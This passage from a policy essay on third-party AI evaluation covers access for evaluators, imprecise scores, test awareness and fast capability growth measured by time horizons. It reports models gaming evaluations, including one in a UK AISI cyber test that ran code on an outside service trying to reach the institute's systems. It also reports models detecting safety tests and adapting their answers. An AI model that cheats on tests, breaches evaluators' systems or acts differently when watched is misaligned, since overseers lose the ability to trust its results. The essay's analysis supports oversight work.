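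Rules are also easier to apply to so few companies. SAG-AFTRA could add coordinators to the contracts covering most American drama because the big studios bargain through one alliance. METR's spring assessment covered the internal models of four leading developers within about a month. A law binding ten companies would cover nearly all the models that most worry evaluators.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial exception. Evaluators can test them after release without permission, and the developer can't ban evaluators for what they find. But by then nobody can recall the model. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

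### No agreed measure, and models that notice the test

AI evaluators have no agreed way to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a clinical monitor can check whether a consent form is dated and a penetration tester can show a client the payroll file they accessed. Part of METR's (2026) criticism of Anthropic's February risk report concerned a survey of Anthropic staff on how they used the company's model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

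Scores on standard tests are less precise than they look. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions, the score would plausibly fall anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a competitor with 87% may be no better. Models also cheat, so evaluators can't treat a score as a measure of skill unless they know how the model got it. In one of UK AISI's cyber tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

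Test awareness is the hardest of these problems because it affects the evidence itself. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and that inconsistencies in the test environment can reveal the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind those findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

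Given the 96% figure, a good result can't rule out that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, though the figure doesn't show that this happened. Evaluators could make their scenarios more realistic, but UK AISI has acknowledged that it also tests only a limited number of scenarios. A bad result is still informative, since it shows that the model misbehaves even when it suspects a test.

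Hospitals also know when a monitor is coming, but the monitor reads records that staff made months earlier, when nobody was watching. In a CBEST exercise, only a few people at the bank know that the attack is a test. An evaluator cannot hide the test from the model in the same way, because the model is what is being tested, but could learn more from records of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Developers usually keep these records private, so test awareness strengthens the case for deep access. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to minimise the risk that models deceive their evaluators, and to allow a safety margin for the limits of their tests.

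### Four doublings or thirty-two

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time skilled people take, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals with about five years' experience on average. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

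Fifteen months passed between HBO's rule and the actors' union's first written standard for coordinators. At METR's rate, that is about four doublings, which would increase a task length of 27 hours to more than 400, or over ten weeks of full-time work. FDA took nine and a half years to finalize its 1977 proposal on monitors. That would be about 32 doublings, a factor of more than three billion, and the resulting task would take a person tens of millions of years of full-time work. This calculation is not a forecast. It only illustrates how little a standard-setter could assume about the technology after such a delay.

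Doublings in AI time horizons are a rougher measure of progress than the arithmetic suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated uncertainty about human completion times, but that a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons.

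Forecasters inside the field have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best models would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) already considered the guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

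Slow institutions therefore hinder AI evaluators more than they hindered monitors or coordinators, but some kinds of rules stay useful longer than others. Good Clinical Practice has called on hospitals to open their records to monitors since 1996, and it has kept that provision through two revisions of how monitors should use the records. A law on AI evaluation could likewise specify who gets access and who reads the report, and leave the choice of tests to guidance that officials can rewrite several times a year.
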